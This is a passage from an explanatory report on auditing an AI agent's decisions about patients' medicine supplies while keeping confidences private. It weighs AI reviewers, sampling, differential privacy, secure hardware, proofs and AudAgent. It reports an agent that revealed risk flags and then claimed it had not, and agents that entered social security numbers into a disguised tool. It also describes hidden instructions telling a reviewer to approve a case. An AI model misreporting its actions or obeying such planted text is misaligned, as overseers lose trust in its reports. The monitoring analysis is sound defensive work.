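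| AI reviewer | Every full record | A verdict on each decision | The reviewing model | Misuse the model does not recognise |
| Aggregate analysis | A summary of each conversation | Common patterns | The models that write and group the summaries | Single cases |
| Differential privacy | A count over everyone's records | The count plus random noise | Whoever counts and adds the noise | Anything about one person |
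| Secure hardware | Encrypted records and an agreed program | The program's output | The chip's maker, and anyone who can touch the machine | Errors in the program or the records |
| Cryptographic proof | Records the clinic has committed to | Whether they satisfy a stated rule | The mathematics and the original entries | Anything nobody can write as a precise rule |

### Two approvals and a log of every look

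Under tiered access, an auditor starts with event data and structured reasons. To read Anna's words with her name replaced, the auditor must state the case and the reason and get a pharmacist's approval. To see her name, the auditor needs approval from both the pharmacist and the privacy officer, and the entry closes after an hour. The software records who looked at what, when and why. In an emergency, the clinician on duty can open the entry without approval, and a second person checks the reason the next day.

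In *I v. Finland* (2008), the European Court of Human Rights held that Finland had failed to protect a nurse's private life because her hospital's access log was too limited to establish who had read her patient file. The nurse, who had HIV, suspected that colleagues had looked at it, but the log showed only the five most recent consultations and identified the department, not the person. In *Pankki S* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that people can normally find out when and why an organisation's staff consulted their data, though usually not which employees did. Anna could therefore ask the clinic whether anyone has opened her entry.

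Two-person approval can turn into a formality. If the approvers have granted all of the last 200 requests, either every request was sound or the approvers aren't reading them. The privacy officer's manager can check by submitting a few requests with bad reasons. The access log also needs protection, because an entry reading "sealed source opened, Ben's case" reveals that somebody reported Ben. The log should have the same access restrictions as the sealed entries, and it should be stored in a hash chain so that an employee who opened an entry out of curiosity cannot delete the evidence unnoticed.

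### How many decisions to read

Suppose the agent made 5,000 decisions last year and misused a confidence in 2% of them, or 100. An auditor picks records at random and reads them in full. The chance that one record shows no misuse is 0.98, so the chance that 150 records all show none is about 0.98¹⁵⁰, or 4.8%. An auditor who reads 150 records therefore has about a 95% chance of finding at least one case, and leaves 97% of the records unread. The chance that the auditor reads the decision about Ben is 3%.

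The sample is much less likely to catch rare misuse. If only ten of the 5,000 decisions misused a confidence, an auditor who read 150 would have only about a 26% chance of finding one. The calculation also assumes that the auditor recognises every misuse. An auditor who misses half the cases has about a 78% chance of finding one when the true rate is 2%. An auditor who finds nothing in 150 records can conclude that the rate is probably below 2%, but not that it is zero.

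The auditor can read fewer records if the clinic's software marks every decision for which the agent retrieved something from another person's chat. Suppose it marks 400, and all 100 misuses are among them. Reading 11 of those at random finds at least one misuse about 96% of the time. This saves the auditor much work and avoids exposing the records of many patients whose files contain nobody else's secrets. It does little for confiders, because a random sample of 150 would have included only about 12 marked decisions. The auditor should still read some unmarked records, in case the software missed a decision it should have marked.

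Someone other than the clinic's managers must draw the sample. In one simple method, the clinic fixes the list of decisions before the auditor chooses a random starting number. Both then use that number to generate the selection, so neither can steer the sample away from an embarrassing case.

### An AI reviewer that reports only a verdict

An auditor can have a model read all 5,000 records and report only whether each one broke a rule. Baek and colleagues' test already used a model to judge transcripts. Suppose the reviewing model catches 90 of the clinic's 100 misuses and wrongly flags 3% of the other 4,900 decisions, or 147. A pharmacist then reads 237 records, 38% of which are real misuses. That is more reading than the random sample requires, but it finds 90 cases instead of about three.

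Those error rates are invented, and the clinic has to measure its own. An auditor can write 100 cases with known faults and slip them into the reviewer's queue, which doesn't require opening a real record. OpenAI recently did something comparable when it had METR stress-test the monitors that watch its models, according to a company statement that Mowshowitz quotes. The planted cases should include faults with no obvious signs, such as an agent reading a relative's accusation and then calling its decision a routine review.

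The reviewer can go wrong by trusting the agent's account of what it did. In Baek and colleagues' refund task, the agent revealed internal risk flags and then wrote that it had not revealed them. A reviewing model should judge the case first from the inputs, messages and tool calls, and see the agent's explanation only afterwards. A model from a different developer is less likely to share the agent's blind spots. The clinic also has to guard against instructions hidden in the text, since a patient's message could include a line telling any reviewer to approve the case.

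An AI reviewer can easily create a new leak. It reads every confidence, so if its logging is on by default, its logs will contain another complete copy. The clinic should switch off content logging for the reviewer and restrict its output to a fixed list of codes, because a free-text verdict such as "relied on the sister's unconfirmed claim" would reveal to the auditor what the clinic had sealed.

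### Patterns across many conversations

Anthropic built Clio (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) to learn how people use its chatbot without having staff read their conversations. A model summarises each conversation and is instructed to leave out private details. Software turns the summaries into embeddings and groups the similar ones. A model then writes a title and description for each group, the system drops groups with too few users, and another model checks the rest for private information. Analysts see only the groups that remain. In a test on 19,476 synthetic conversations with known topics, Clio recovered the mix of topics with about 94% accuracy.

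At the clinic, a system like this could show an auditor that 60 patients had lost part of their supply after messages from relatives, and that most of them had been told about a routine review. The auditor would learn something important without reading anyone's chat. But if Ben's case were the only one, the system would leave it out, because the minimum group size that protects Anna also hides a mistake that affects only one patient.

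Clio's privacy depends on models following instructions. Green and colleagues found that models often repeat private details even when told not to, so Clio checks at several stages, but these checks can't guarantee privacy. An attacker who could add conversations might also fill a group with nearly identical messages about Ben, so that it reached the minimum size even though only Anna's message was real. In 2025, Google researchers proposed a similar system, Urania, which uses differential privacy to put a mathematical limit on this risk.

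### Counts with noise added

Differential privacy is a limit on how much a published result can depend on one person. Let *D* be the clinic's records and *D′* the same records without Anna's data. A method *M* of producing the result satisfies the limit if, for every set of possible results *S*,

P[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ *e*^ε × P[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*]

and the same holds with *D* and *D′* swapped. The number ε sets the strength, and smaller values give more privacy. At ε = 0.5, *e*^ε is about 1.65, so no result becomes more than 1.65 times as likely because Anna's data are there. If Ben thought it equally likely that she was in the count or not, seeing the result could raise his estimate from 50% to at most 62%.

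The usual way to release a count is to add random noise from a Laplace distribution, a curve with a sharp peak at zero. If each person can change the count by at most one, the noise has a scale of 1/ε = 2 and a standard deviation of 2√2, or about 2.8. Suppose the clinic cut 140 patients' supplies last year after a report from somebody else. The published figure will be within six of 140 about 95% of the time, accurate enough for any conclusion an auditor would want to draw. For Ben's case alone, the true count is 0 or 1, but the published figure might be −2 or 4, so an auditor can't learn anything useful about him from it, which is the purpose of the method.

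The condition that each person changes the count by at most one is easy to break. If Anna reported five patients, removing her data could lower the count by five. The clinic must then either count only one report per person or add five times as much noise, with a standard deviation of about 14. Repeated releases also weaken the limit, because their values of ε add up. Twelve monthly counts at 0.5 give a total of 6, and *e*⁶ is about 400, which leaves Anna with almost no guaranteed protection. The clinic should set a total ε for the year and divide it among a few figures.

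Noise also makes it easier for a dishonest clinic to misreport a count. If it publishes 120 when the true count is 140, the auditor cannot tell from the figure whether the clinic added noise or lied, so somebody has to check how the clinic counted. An auditor who has signed a confidentiality agreement may as well see the exact number. Differential privacy is more useful for figures that the clinic publishes or sends to its software supplier.

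### Secure hardware and cryptographic proofs

With secure hardware, the clinic and the auditor first agree on a checking program and record its hash. A secure processor runs the program in encrypted memory that the machine's owner cannot normally read. The processor signs a statement containing the program's hash, so the auditor can confirm that it is the agreed program. The clinic releases the keys to the logs only after this check, and only the program's output leaves the machine. An AI reviewer could run this way, so that nobody at its hosting company could read Anna's message.

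Secure hardware gives the weakest protection against someone with physical access to the machine. In October 2025, researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that uses equipment costing less than $1,000 to read a server's memory traffic and extract secret keys from Intel's and AMD's protected environments. If the machine is kept in the clinic, the people being audited are best placed to attack it. A cloud company's data centre is safer if the auditor trusts that company. Secure hardware also cannot detect whether the logs it was given are complete.

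A zero-knowledge proof removes the need to trust a chip. It lets the clinic convince an auditor that its hidden records satisfy a rule while revealing nothing else about them. Suppose the rule is that a pharmacist approves every cut before it takes effect. For each decision, the clinic's software sets *x* to 1 if approval was missing and 0 if it was there, chooses a random number *r*, and stores the commitment

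*C* = *gˣhʳ*

where *g* and *h* are public values. The random number hides *x*, but the clinic cannot later claim a different *x*. Multiplying commitments adds the numbers inside them. The auditor therefore multiplies all 5,000 together, and the clinic reveals the sum of the *x* values and the sum of the *r* values. If these match the product and the *x* values sum to zero, no cut lacked approval. The clinic must also prove that every *x* is 0 or 1, since otherwise it could cancel a missing approval with a −1.

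The proof is very strong evidence about a narrow question. It will still succeed if the software recorded an approval that nobody gave. And no formula can express whether one unconfirmed message was enough reason to cut a patient's painkillers.

Cryptographers can also prove that a particular model produced a given output, which would stop a clinic from passing off one model's decision as another's. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) did this for a model with 13 billion parameters in just under 15 minutes per proof. At that speed, proving 5,000 decisions would take about 52 days on one machine. Newer methods may be faster, but even an instant proof would show only that the model ran as claimed, not that its decision about Ben was fair.

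Tiered access, a sample of the marked decisions and a tested AI reviewer should be enough for a clinic of ordinary size. Cryptographic proofs make more sense for a large operator whose auditors or customers have reason to distrust its staff.

### Checking an agent against its privacy policy

All seven designs review decisions after the agent has made them. *AudAgent*, by Zheng, Chen and Hu, describes software that checks an agent while it works and can stop it. The software runs on the user's device and compares the agent's actions with the privacy policy meant to govern them.

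Four language models first read the policy and turn it into a list. Each item gives a type of data, how the company collects it, what the company may use it for, who may receive it and how long the company may keep it. The program accepts an item when enough of the models agree on it. While the agent runs, a local tool based on Presidio looks for personal data in everything that passes between the user, the model and outside services.

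The program then follows each piece of data through a series of permitted states. An email address might move from "collected" to "used for the task" to "disclosed to Google's office software", with a timer that expires after 30 days. If the agent sends the address to a service that the policy does not allow, the program finds no permitted next state and reports a violation. It also reports a violation for any sensitive data that the policy does not cover.

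In a demonstration, a user added a rule against sending certain personal addresses to outside tools, then asked an agent to find a friend's details online and save them. AudAgent detected the agent putting the friend's email address into a web search. In blocking mode, AudAgent could have prevented the search.

Zheng and colleagues also tested how four agents handled US social security numbers, which none of the four companies' policies specifically protected. All four agents refused to enter a number into a web search tool. When the researchers disguised the search tool as one for saving files, only the agent based on GPT-4o still refused. The DeepSeek agent warned the user and asked for confirmation, while the Claude and Gemini agents entered the number. With a rule against collecting or disclosing these numbers, AudAgent detected and blocked every agent's attempts. The test used one type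 of data and older models, so it is poor evidence of how these companies' agents behave now, but it does show that a fixed rule outside the model can block disclosures the model would otherwise make.

How well the software reads a policy depends on how the company wrote it. Claude found 12 types of data in DeepSeek's policy, and at least three of the four models agreed on 11. In Gemini's policy, which does not follow the usual structure, Claude found 20, and at least three models agreed on only 12. Software can test a clinic's promise to delete messages after 12 months, but some statements are too vague to check, such as OpenAI's that it considers "a number of factors" when deciding how long to keep data.

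AudAgent would probably have passed the decision about Ben. It could recognise Anna's name and phone number, but "my brother is selling his painkillers" has no fixed format that Presidio could detect. The program also reduces every purpose to "relevant" or "irrelevant", and Anna's report was relevant to Ben's care. But the clinic's rule is that the agent must not cut a patient's medicine because of one unconfirmed message. To enforce that, the software would have to record where each memory came from. If a cut followed a memory from another person's chat, the software would have to block it until a pharmacist approved it. The clinic could build such a check on AudAgent's principle, since the check depends on the source of the memory and not on the meaning of Anna's words.

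### Conversations the provider cannot read

Every method so far works only if somebody can open the record. That cannot be assumed for the WhatsApp mode that Meta launched on 13 May 2026, which processes a user's conversation with Meta AI inside hardware that Meta built to keep itself from seeing the conversation. Christakis had proposed a similar design, called Sealed Mode, in the first part of the study cited earlier, and describes Meta's version as the first mass-market case of confidentiality by design instead of by promise.

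The mode has a large advantage because it guards a conversation against being hacked, reported to the police, or exposed in a lawsuit. People with the most to fear from exposure, such as someone who tells a chatbot that they are gay before telling anyone else, would no longer depend on a company's retention settings. They would still have to trust the hardware, and anyone who can unlock their phone may be able to read the chat.

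If a conversation is sealed, nobody else can check it or act on it. OpenAI could not have warned the FBI about the Florida stalker if it had been unable to read his messages. An auditor could not find out whether a chatbot had encouraged a user's delusions. If the Tumbler Ridge killer's conversation with ChatGPT had been sealed, the survivors could have learned how it answered only if the killer had kept a copy.

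Christakis points out that this reopens the old argument about encrypted messaging, except that a messaging company only carries its users' words, while an AI company's own product writes half of each chat. That weakens the case for a mode that nobody can inspect, because a company ought to be accountable for its product's replies.

Some of the loss is avoidable. The model can urge a user in danger to call the emergency services, even though it cannot call them itself. Auditors can test the same model with invented users in distress, which shows how it usually responds but not what it said to a particular user. A user who has been harmed can choose to hand over their own copy of the conversation.

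An unreadable mode is therefore reasonable when a person is talking about their own life and the AI only replies, but not when the AI makes decisions about other people. If Anna had made her report in such a mode and the agent could still have cut Ben's supply, he would have faced an accusation that no pharmacist, regulator or judge could read. A clinic could still offer the mode for patients' own worries, with a button that sends a passage they choose to the pharmacist. Anna could then see exactly which words would leave the conversation before deciding whether to send them.
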